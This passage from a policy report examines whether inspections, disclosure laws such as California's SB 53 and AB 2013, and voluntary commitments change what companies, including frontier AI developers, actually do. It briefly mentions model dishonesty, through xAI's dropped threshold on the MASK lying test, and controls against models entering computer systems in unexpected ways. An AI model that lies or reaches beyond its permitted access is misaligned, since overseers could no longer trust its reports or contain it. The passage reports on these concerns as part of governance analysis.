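### Does pressure work without trust?

Randomised workplace inspections provide stronger evidence about cause and effect. California's safety regulator chose some companies in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had not been inspected. All were single-site firms, and the data ran from 1996 to 2006.

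After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, with no detectable harm to sales, employment or firm survival. A US Department of Labor review rated the evidence as moderate because the researchers didn't know exactly which firms had been in the lottery and had to choose the comparison group themselves.

The same team later studied a federal programme run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), where they knew which workplaces the lottery had picked and which it had not. The trial covered 13,251 of the country's more hazardous workplaces. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, an inspection reduced serious injuries by about 4% over the inspection year and the next three. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance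 (p-value = 0.07).

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates a larger effect of 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection, over five years. The estimates cover different periods. About a quarter of the workplaces not selected in a given year were inspected within the next three years, which makes inspections look less effective unless researchers adjust for it.

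None of these studies measured trust. Because officials chose workplaces by lottery, the inspected group should have contained about the same share of distrustful managers as the uninspected group. The results show that a regulator can improve safety without first gaining firms' trust, but the improvement might have come mostly from firms that already trusted it. Inspections also combine pressure with advice, since an inspector who points out a missing guardrail gives the manager useful information as well as a reason to fear the next visit.

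OSHA's press releases show more clearly how pressure can work when fines are small. In 2009 the agency told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection passed a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. A workplace with penalties just above the cutoff was probably much like one with penalties just below it, except that OSHA told local newspapers about the penalties. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to estimate how publicity affected other firms.

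After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations when inspected, and also had fewer serious accidents. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. That estimate is less certain than the basic result, because Johnson's 2017 working paper of the same title gave a deliberately cautious figure of at least 40.

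The fines alone can't easily explain such a large effect. OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1% of workplaces in 2016, so p was low, and F was usually modest. Publicity increased R, and managers at neighbouring firms wanted to avoid similar publicity. The publicity may also have raised their estimate of p by reminding them that OSHA existed.

A press release produced improvement only in places with strong labour unions. Johnson's explanation is that workers with more bargaining power can use the bad news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. News coverage also helped, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published study. A press release can therefore work even if the firm doesn't believe that OSHA is fair or competent, as long as its workers believe what OSHA has published about the firm.

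Fines may still matter more than the managers of large companies admit. Johnson's working paper cites research by Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward, which found that environmental inspections ending in a fine substantially reduced violations across the state, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect. Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham similarly found, in *Sources of Corporate Environmental Performance*, that stricter rules and growing political pressure had brought large improvements at 14 pulp mills in four countries over 30 years.

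### Do these results apply to a few very rich companies?

A frontier developer is more like the large chemical companies than like an electroplater that one large fine could bankrupt. The chemical companies cared more about publicity than about fines, but the fines their managers described were small for companies of their size. The interviews are therefore weak evidence of how a company would react to losing 3% of its turnover. Because the EU's fine grows with the company's turnover, it could frighten a rich developer about as much as an ordinary fine frightens a smaller firm.

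Some penalties, such as prison, are as unpleasant for a manager at a rich company as for one at a poor company. A manager at one large chemical company remembered a training course that warned plant managers they were responsible for violations even if they hadn't known about them. Managers also care what their colleagues think. *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies* used invented scenarios to ask managers about environmental offences. The most effective deterrents included credible legal sanctions and the prospect that important people within the firm would find out.

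It is harder to tell who feels a duty to comply in a company than in the case of a single taxpayer, because executives may distrust the government while the staff who prepare safety reports agree with the rule. Thornton and colleagues note that corporate compliance officers are often professionals, such as engineers, with their own sense of duty. There is also some evidence that trust affects senior managers. Murphy describes a study of multinational companies by Chan Kim and Renée Mauborgne, in which the heads of subsidiaries complied more with strategic decisions if they trusted head office. But head office could presumably replace them, so their relationship with it differed from a developer's relationship with a state attorney general.

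Few AI staff belong to unions, but they probably have more bargaining power than most of the workers in Johnson's study because rival developers compete to hire them. Backlash among OpenAI employees led the company's president to withdraw a planned political donation. A credible public finding that a developer had hidden a dangerous test result might therefore drive away researchers as well as customers. But staff who distrust the government as much as their employers do might dismiss the finding as political.

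The condition also leaves out two options open to rich companies, which can challenge a rule in court or lobby the legislature to change it. The manager of a smaller chemical company complained that a big company's lawyers "could stall the legal action for years". A tax-scheme investor who distrusted the Tax Office could do little besides refuse to pay. A distrustful developer can obey a rule while paying lawyers to fight it, so its compliance rate may be a poor measure of its distrust.

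The biggest difference may be in what a regulator can see. A safety inspector can spot a missing guardrail, and anyone can check online whether a developer has published a safety framework. For publication, p is close to 100% if the regulator is willing to act, and c is low, so even a developer that distrusts the government will probably publish something.

Officials find it much harder to judge whether the document is candid. Suppose a developer finds an ambiguous sign that an unreleased model can help with a cyberattack. If it gave the state one vague sentence instead of ten detailed pages, officials who had never seen the test would struggle to tell what was missing. With p close to zero, the fine and the bad publicity drop out of the condition, and the developer writes the ten pages only if c + k is less than d. Distrust raises k and lowers d, so it should reduce candour more than other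 parts of compliance, unless an outside auditor raises p or a believable promise of secrecy lowers k.

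## Do disclosure laws get AI developers to disclose?

A disclosure law has the least effect when a company publishes the required document and nothing else happens. It has more effect if the document is accurate and detailed enough to be useful, and the most if the company changes its conduct as a result.

California's two disclosure laws for AI developers have applied only since January 2026. New York City's law on employers who use AI in hiring has applied for longer, and researchers and state auditors have examined it closely.

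### Hiring algorithms in New York City

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes the law as the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Hiring software can discriminate without its users noticing. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) cites a tool that marked applicants down if their CVs contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club".

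An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, post the results online and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool passes 25% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of illegal discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

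In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for these documents as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They covered 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates.

| Employers | Number searched | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
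| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers posted both documents.

These numbers suggest mass disobedience but don't prove it. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence. Two employers using identical software could therefore have different duties, depending on how much weight their recruiters give the score. Outsiders can't see that, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it is exempt. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which a missing audit may mean that the employer is breaking the law or that it doesn't use a covered tool. When the researchers had Consumer Reports email the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

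Some employers seem to have hidden bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it.

Those clients may have made a sensible calculation. The city can fine an employer at most $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 a year. A published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a federal discrimination case that costs far more. In the compliance condition, k (the expected harm from handing over information) could exceed any fine even for an employer that trusted the city completely. No federal agency had promised a safe harbour for employers that published honest results.

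Companies were also very unlikely to be fined. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help with its decisions.

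The department had mostly waited for complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department received very few complaints and did not check whether its complaint system worked. Even a working hotline would miss many problems, because applicants can't complain about software they don't know about.

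The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and its attitude to enforcement has since changed. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, a 36-person research division and a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash. The settlement concerned delivery workers' pay, so it shows that the department can punish a large company but not that it will enforce the bias audit rules.

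Local Law 144 did change how some employers hired. One employer told the researchers that it used hiring algorithms elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service also reported that wary employers were stepping back from the tools. Whether applicants benefited depends on how these employers chose people instead, since human recruiters can also be biased and employers don't have to publish impact ratios for their decisions.

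Employers had reasons not to disclose even if they trusted the city. They could decide for themselves whether the law covered them, they faced little chance of a fine, and an honest report could help somebody sue them. California's law on training data has at least two of these weaknesses.

### Training data in California

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the data they used to develop it. The summary must cover matters such as where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it.

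OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published disclosures, which *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares. OpenAI's is short and describes its sources in broad categories, such as publicly available data, partner data, and material from users and human trainers. Google's is about as short and covers all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube, though Google does acknowledge that the data may include copyrighted works and personal information. Anthropic's is the most detailed, and in it the company tries to address every item on the law's list. The law therefore did well at getting developers to publish, at least among these three companies.

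Shen and the other researchers, all at Stanford University, think it did badly on everything else. They group its shortcomings into three gaps, which are useful for judging any disclosure law.

The specification gap is the gap between a law's purpose and the information it requires. Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a company trained a model on her book. AB 2013 requires the company to say whether its datasets contain copyrighted works, but she can't learn from a "yes" about millions of documents whether her book is one of them. She would need what Shen and colleagues call membership access, the ability to submit a particular text and learn whether it was in the training data, which AB 2013 does not require. Lobbying also weakened the bill. Early drafts required "a description" of the datasets, but the final law requires "a high-level summary", and developers may give the amount of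 data as a general range.

A disclosure law can require more than anyone can enforce. California's AB 2013 names no enforcer, so the attorney general would probably have to use the state's general unfair competition law, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private citizens can sue only if the missing disclosure itself cost them money. AB 2013 also sets no standard format, which makes developers' disclosures hard to compare. The European Commission, by contrast, has issued a template for the training-data summaries that the AI Act requires, and it can fine developers that break the rules.

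Checking whether a summary is true is harder still. A model can learn from a text without reproducing it, so nobody can reliably reconstruct the training data by questioning the model. Shen and colleagues compare the problem to American food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI disclosure. Although vitamins are far easier to measure than training data, the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994 and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Federal regulators later gave up random testing.

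The impact gap is the gap between publishing information and changing what developers do or what the public understands. The Stanford team judged that none of the three companies' documents is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to lead to a change in training practices. The team assessed the documents soon after the law took effect, and researchers have not yet measured whether developers changed their data collection to avoid having to describe it.

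Developers also have the same reason to be vague as New York's employers. Saying candidly where their data came from could help an author sue them for copyright infringement, which would cost them much more than $2,500.

### xAI's constitutional challenge

xAI sued in federal court in 2025, before AB 2013 took effect, to have the law blocked. It makes two constitutional arguments. The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people to speak as well as its power to silence them, and xAI says the law compels speech. The Fifth Amendment protects private property, and xAI says the law would destroy its trade secrets by making it publish them. Its complaint calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would show rivals how xAI develops its models. The company also argues that the law never explains how consumers would use the information, so competitors would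 be the ones to benefit.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this last argument resembles the specification gap. But they conclude that laws should require more useful information, while xAI concludes that California should not require it at all.

The trade-secret argument depends on how much detail the law requires. If a few general paragraphs are enough, xAI could copy the style of OpenAI's document and reveal almost nothing. If the law requires much more, xAI's fear is more reasonable, but then some of its rivals may be breaking the law.

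The lawsuit is weak evidence that xAI rejects California's right to regulate it. Two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI published the kind of safety framework the law requires. If xAI objected mainly to the state's authority, it would have had reason to resist SB 53 as well as the law it sued over. Its behaviour fits better with an objection to revealing its data, although publishing a framework may have been too small a burden to be worth fighting.

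The trade-secret argument is also weaker against SB 53, because the law lets developers redact confidential material. Both laws could be vulnerable to the First Amendment argument, since SB 53 also compels companies to speak.

### What SB 53 requires

California's legislature designed SB 53 to demand less than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed. In its analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch". The law lets developers choose their own safety measures but requires them to describe those measures, follow them and tell the state when something goes wrong.

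A large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must publish a safety framework on its website and review it at least once a year. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It must also follow its own framework, so a promise that was once voluntary can become enforceable. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to make the promise vaguer.

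When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report with much the same contents as the Illinois law requires. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Developers give the state other information in confidence. They must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries cover a period when the public may not know that a model exists. The reports are exempt from public records requests.

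SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish employees who work on these risks for telling the authorities about a serious danger or a violation of the law, and a large developer must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. These rules could make the other duties more effective, because the engineer who ran a test will notice what a vague report leaves out, which officials might miss. A developer that expects its engineers to speak up has to consider itself more likely to get caught.

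Only the attorney general can seek the law's fines of up to $1 million per violation, but employees who suffer retaliation for whistleblowing can sue the developer themselves.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies currently fall under SB 53, but it also states that no current model has reached the law's computing threshold, which would mean the law covers no one. The largest developers have behaved as if it covers them. Smaller companies may be harder to classify, because outsiders can only estimate how much computing power went into a model. If one of them publishes no framework, the public may be unable to tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law, as with a New York employer that posts no audit.

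### What the developers published

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version of 12 developers' safety frameworks, including what large American developers published around the time SB 53 took effect and afterwards. The table counts commitments that changed in the first revision of an existing framework in 2026.

| Developer | Documents since December 2025 | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
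|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025, last revised July 2026); Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February 2026) and four later versions | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework (April 2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, second version (February 2026) | 9 | 4 | 8 |
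| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026), alongside its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 | No revision | No revision | No revision |
| xAI | Frontier AI framework (December 2025, revised June 2026) | 24 | 10 | 10 |

The collection also includes Amazon and Nvidia, but it has nothing from either company newer than February 2025. That doesn't show a violation, since a company may fall outside the law or leave an old framework unchanged.

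All six companies in the table had published frameworks before the law required them, so SB 53 didn't start the practice. It more clearly affected the timing and form of the documents. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework 13 days before the law took effect, and its section on revisions follows the wording of SB 53 almost exactly. Anthropic now has one document written for regulators and another that sets out its own policy. Some promises, such as those on security audits, have moved from the second to the first, so readers need both to know what Anthropic has promised. The company has also withdrawn the first three versions of the compliance framework from the website that hosts it. A changelog lists the differences between versions, but nobody outside the company can check it.

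In at least one case, a legal minimum seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary practice. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. The new version changes this to at least every 12 months. In the changelog, Microsoft attributes the change to aligning with "regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice both call for a yearly review.

Meta made a bigger change and disclosed it plainly in its changelog. Under its earlier framework, Meta would not release a model rated "high" risk. The new one allows release if Meta has put in place safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. This is how SB 53 is meant to work. The law doesn't stop a developer from loosening its rules, but journalists, customers and staff can see the change.

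xAI published no explanation that Zhu could find for any of its four revisions. The latest, in June 2026, changed or added 44 commitments. In the previous version xAI had said it would deploy a system only if the model was dishonest in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie. The new version has no such number and promises a more general judgement about whether each risk is acceptable. SB 53 requires a published justification for a "material modification" but does not define the term, so a court might have to decide whether xAI broke the law.

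### How much do developers say about changes?

Zhu studies whether readers can learn what has changed in a framework from the developer's own account of the revision. This matters because few people will compare two long documents line by line.

Zhu broke each framework into commitments, meaning statements that the company will do, intends to do or may do something, and matched each commitment in the old version to its counterpart in the new one. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected, for example, the scope of the promise, the threshold that triggers it, or how firmly it binds the company. Replacing "will" with "may" is a material change, unlike rewording that keeps the same force.

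The last step was to compare each material change with the company's changelog or announcement. Zhu sorted the changes into three groups:

- A change was announced if the account would tell a reader that this commitment had changed and in which direction.
- It was partially announced if the account mentioned the commitment, or the class of commitments it belongs to, without saying what had happened to it.
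- It was silent if the account did not identify the change at all.

Twelve developers had frameworks, but only seven had revised theirs under a new version label. Zhu traced 12 of those companies' revisions, with 710 commitments in all. Since xAI gave no account of its four revisions, the silence rates cover eight revisions by six companies. These contained M = 392 material changes, of which P = 134 were partially announced and S = 118 were silent:

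strict rate = (S + P) / M = 252 / 392 = 64%

lenient rate = S / M = 118 / 392 = 30%

Nearly two-thirds of the material changes were not clearly announced. The record looks either bad or merely sloppy, depending on how one judges the 134 changes in between. One of them concerned Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old version gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, while the new one refers only to "historical rates". The announcement said that Google DeepMind had "sharpened" its definitions, which gave readers little reason to expect that it had removed a number.

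OpenAI weakened one of its commitments without saying so. Its first framework promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. The 2025 version has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and this change is not among the 12 items in the changelog.

Zhu also found that companies loosened their existing commitments more often than they tightened them. Across all 12 revisions, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments, or 75%, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That percentage leaves out 173 new commitments. If those counted as strengthening, the share would fall to about 48%.

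Whether a commitment was weakened is also partly a matter of judgement. Zhu counts a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one way and looser in another. The figure is 70% without these mixed cases. Anthropic, for instance, dropped a rule requiring a full assessment after a fourfold increase in a measure of computing power, and now publishes risk reports every three to six months. Zhu counts this as weakening, although regular reports might catch some dangers that the old rule would have missed.

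Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, they did not clearly announce 70% of the weakened commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones. On the lenient measure, the figures were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies seem to mention the general subject about equally often in both cases, but are less likely to say that they weakened a commitment than that they strengthened one. Zhu doesn't infer that companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may just be more interested in what they have added.

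### How reliable is the study?

A version of Anthropic's Claude first coded the commitments, and Zhu then reviewed the uncertain or disputed cases. Other runs and versions of Claude checked the results. Zhu also wrote the coding rules, and no other person coded the commitments independently. The checks show that the rules give fairly consistent results when Claude applies them, but people might apply them differently. It is also awkward that Claude did so much of the work, because Anthropic is one of the companies under study.

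The least reliable judgement is whether a company had announced a change. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between coders, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Two other Claude models recoded a sample, and on this question they scored only 0.59 and 0.60 against the study's final codes, below the usual minimum of 0.667. They scored above 0.9 on whether a change was material and on its direction. So the finding that most changes loosened a commitment is more reliable than the exact rate of unannounced changes. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

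The result also depends on how finely one divides the text. Zhu recalculated the strict rate by section, counting a section as announced if the company had clearly announced any change in it, and got 49%.

These figures make Anthropic look worse than they would if they covered all its revisions. Anthropic published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for five of its seven revisions since 2024. The silence rates exclude those five because their redlines disclosed every change. But Anthropic published no redline for version 3.0, its largest revision, and did not clearly announce 58 of the 86 material changes in it.

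SB 53 has not visibly improved disclosure. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before January 2026 and 67% for the five after it. Different companies revised their frameworks in the two periods, so the rise doesn't show that the law made them less open. A likelier explanation for the lack of improvement is that SB 53 requires companies to justify their changes rather than list them. A company can write a long and sincere justification without saying what changed. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it explained at length why it was giving up some unilateral commitments, but never mentioned that it had dropped its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

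Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. This would take them little work, since they already know what they edited. Trust would also matter less, because readers could check the list against the two texts.

### Comparison with voluntary disclosure

Developers might have published just as much without any law. The best available comparison is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose about their models. According to Zhu, its three editions, from 2023 to 2025, show an initial improvement followed by a decline. The latest edition came out just before the two Californian laws took effect, so it is a reasonable baseline for mostly voluntary disclosure.

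The decline strengthens the case for legal duties. Companies became less willing to share information within about two years, while they were competing harder and had more to lose in copyright suits. A law can at least stop them from withdrawing a document altogether.

Training data would be a good place to look for an effect in the index's next edition. According to Shen and colleagues, the index has ten indicators on data, including its size, how the developer processed it and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose much of the same information. But the index records whether a company discloses a type of information, not whether a published promise later changes without notice. A developer could improve its score by publishing a compliance document while quietly loosening its safety framework.

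### Disclosure as evidence for later laws

Supporters of SB 53 do not expect publication alone to make AI safe. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, described its measures as "evidence-generating transparency". On this view, the published documents are mainly for the people who will write the next law.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, makes the argument at more length. Policymakers risk locking in a bad policy if they write a rule too early and failing to prevent serious harm if they write it too late. Because companies hold much of the expertise and evidence, California trusts them to design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions, and gives public bodies power to check some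 of what they claim. The slogan and the approach come from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after his veto.

This defence sets a standard that is easier to meet than an immediate change in conduct, and SB 53 partly meets it. Zhu could trace hundreds of changes only because the companies had published successive versions of their frameworks. A legislator who reads the results can see a specific flaw in the law and an easy way to fix it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, but too soon to have learned much from California's experience.

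The defence is weaker if the evidence is vague or unchecked. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that "mere transparency is insufficient" when developers themselves report growing biological and cyber risks. Ziosi and the other writers partly agree. They say that SB 53 should not be the final step, and that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Their support for the law isn't entirely disinterested, since Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the earlier California report, has since joined Anthropic, and another contributor now works at the state office that receives the incident reports.

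The two sides disagree mostly about how quickly dangerous abilities will develop. Two or three years of imperfect reports could lead to much better rules if development is slow, but if it is fast, the state may still be collecting evidence when it needs to act.

Distrust should matter most in the risk summaries that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services about models they use internally, but outsiders can't judge these either. The summaries are confidential, for good reason, so researchers can't repeat Zhu's study on them. From 2027, the office must give the legislature an annual anonymised account of safety incidents. If it also published the number and typical length of the risk summaries, and how often it had to ask for more detail, outsiders could get some idea of how candid developers are without seeing any secrets.

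## Does published guidance change what developers do?

When a developer does what government guidance recommends, the guidance may not be the reason. The company may have worked that way already, or it may expect customers or courts to treat the guidance as the standard for a careful developer. In either case, it can follow guidance from a government it distrusts. The government's credibility matters most when a company would change its conduct only if it believed the advice.

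Any of these motives can lead to the same published document, so the most useful evidence comes from points where the guidance recommends something a company wasn't already doing.

### Guidance with no penalty

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that writes technical standards, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework describes a general method for identifying, measuring and managing an AI system's risks, and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. A developer that already tested its models before release could therefore say its routine was consistent with the framework without changing anything.

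There is little public evidence that frontier developers did more than that. Barrett, Newman and Nonnecke compared AI companies with the framework in 2023, but a single comparison can show only that a company's practice resembles the advice. To show that the framework changed the practice, a researcher would also need to know what the company did before January 2023. Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after comparison for the frontier developers.

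In 2024, NIST's AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI, wrote more specific guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, including a section on protecting model weights from theft. Some indirect evidence on weight security comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which is based on a search of 16 companies' public documents up to the end of 2024. For 11 of the companies, the search found no adequate evidence of any of the weight-security measures it covered. But the guidance was only months old by then, and a company with excellent security may have good reason not to describe it.

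The same study shows why joining a government's project is weak evidence of trust. All 16 companies belonged to the AI Safety Institute's consortium, but the researchers found no evidence that members used it to give the government non-public information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements that let the institute test their models directly. Both companies risked leaks and unwelcome findings by signing, so the agreements are better evidence of trust than membership. But they may also have signed because they wanted the institute's expertise on national security or good relations with Washington.

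NIST's guidance may have more influence through other people. A customer can write it into a contract, and a lawyer can cite it to argue that a developer was careless. A developer that chose to follow a federal document instead of Illinois's own rules would also be bound by that document, even if the developer had a low opinion of the agency that wrote it.

### Promises made at a government's request

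In July 2023 the Biden White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had made eight voluntary commitments on AI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined the following year. The companies promised to:

- test their models for dangerous abilities, with outside help;
- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
- protect model weights;
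- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- mark AI-generated sound and images;
- publish their models' abilities and limits;
- study the risks to society;
- use AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The White House attached no penalties and set up no system for checking progress.

Wang and the other researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For weight security, for example, they asked whether a company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, a programme to detect threats from insiders, and limits on which staff could access the weights. A company scored a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the question asked. Two researchers independently scored each company on each question. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with the whole team.

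The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. Scores varied even more between promises:

| Promise, or part of one | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 100% |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Share information with other companies | 56% |
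| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |
| Share information with governments | 12.5% |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0% |

The 92% score for marking AI-generated material is too generous, because companies that made no sound or image models got the points automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. One passage of the study gives 22.9% for weight security, but 17% fits its count of the companies that scored points.

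These scores measure what companies have shown in public, which may differ from what they have done. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything, so a company with strong but secret security would score zero on security. For sharing information with governments, the researchers gave credit only if a company shared non-public information through a specific arrangement. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had one, so the low score on this commitment may not reflect distrust.

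The study also has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They also attribute the perfect score for reporting what models can do to market forces, since a company that sells a model has a commercial reason to advertise its abilities. Companies had less commercial reason to publish details of their security or pay outsiders to find flaws, and they scored badly on both.

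Companies may have done well at marking AI-generated material because the industry had a shared technical standard for it. Six of the eight companies with sound or image models sat on the steering committee of the group that writes the standard. They could adopt it knowing that competitors were doing the same, and outsiders could check files to see whether they had.

Some of the other promises, such as working on "protecting children", were too vague to break. Meta got the point for its partnerships with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, so the scores are probably higher than they would be under a stricter reading of the promises.

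The promise companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 was easier to check. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress a few days before the Paris meeting and pointed to its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023. That framework already ruled out further development of any model whose risk stayed above "high" after safeguards. Anthropic's policy also dated from 2023, so both companies already had the kind of document they promised in Seoul.

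The Seoul promise probably had more effect on companies without a framework. Amazon's latest framework in Zhu's collection dates from February 2025, the month of the deadline, which suggests that the promise at least affected its timing. The exact number of signatories that met the deadline is harder to establish. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, but that number includes revisions of old frameworks and frameworks published in the ten months after the deadline.

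Even if few companies changed their practices immediately, their voluntary promises may have made later laws easier to pass. By the time California and the EU wrote rules about safety frameworks, the leading developers already had them, so they could hardly object that the idea was unworkable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and rates developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest in design, but includes them because they are what actually governs the most capable models. Rost did all the ratings alone and presents the comparison as a set of hypotheses.

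### The White House accord of 2026

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 repeats some of the weaknesses of the 2023 commitments. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what they agreed to. According to *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026), the text does not specify who will choose the outside auditors or what standards they will apply. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, compared the arrangement to companies "grading each other's homework" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, 2026), though he thought this was still better than each company grading only its own.

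Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the particular company and let the public verify the results. The accord became more precise on 3 December, when officials and the six companies agreed on dates. Each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for controls that, among other things, stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

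Outside audits are probably the best test of whether the accord changes what companies do. Illinois will not require them until 2028, so a company that completes a serious audit in 2027 will have acted before the law required it to. Journalists can easily find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but the public will learn little about the audit unless the company or the auditor publishes the findings.

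### An easier way to meet a binding law

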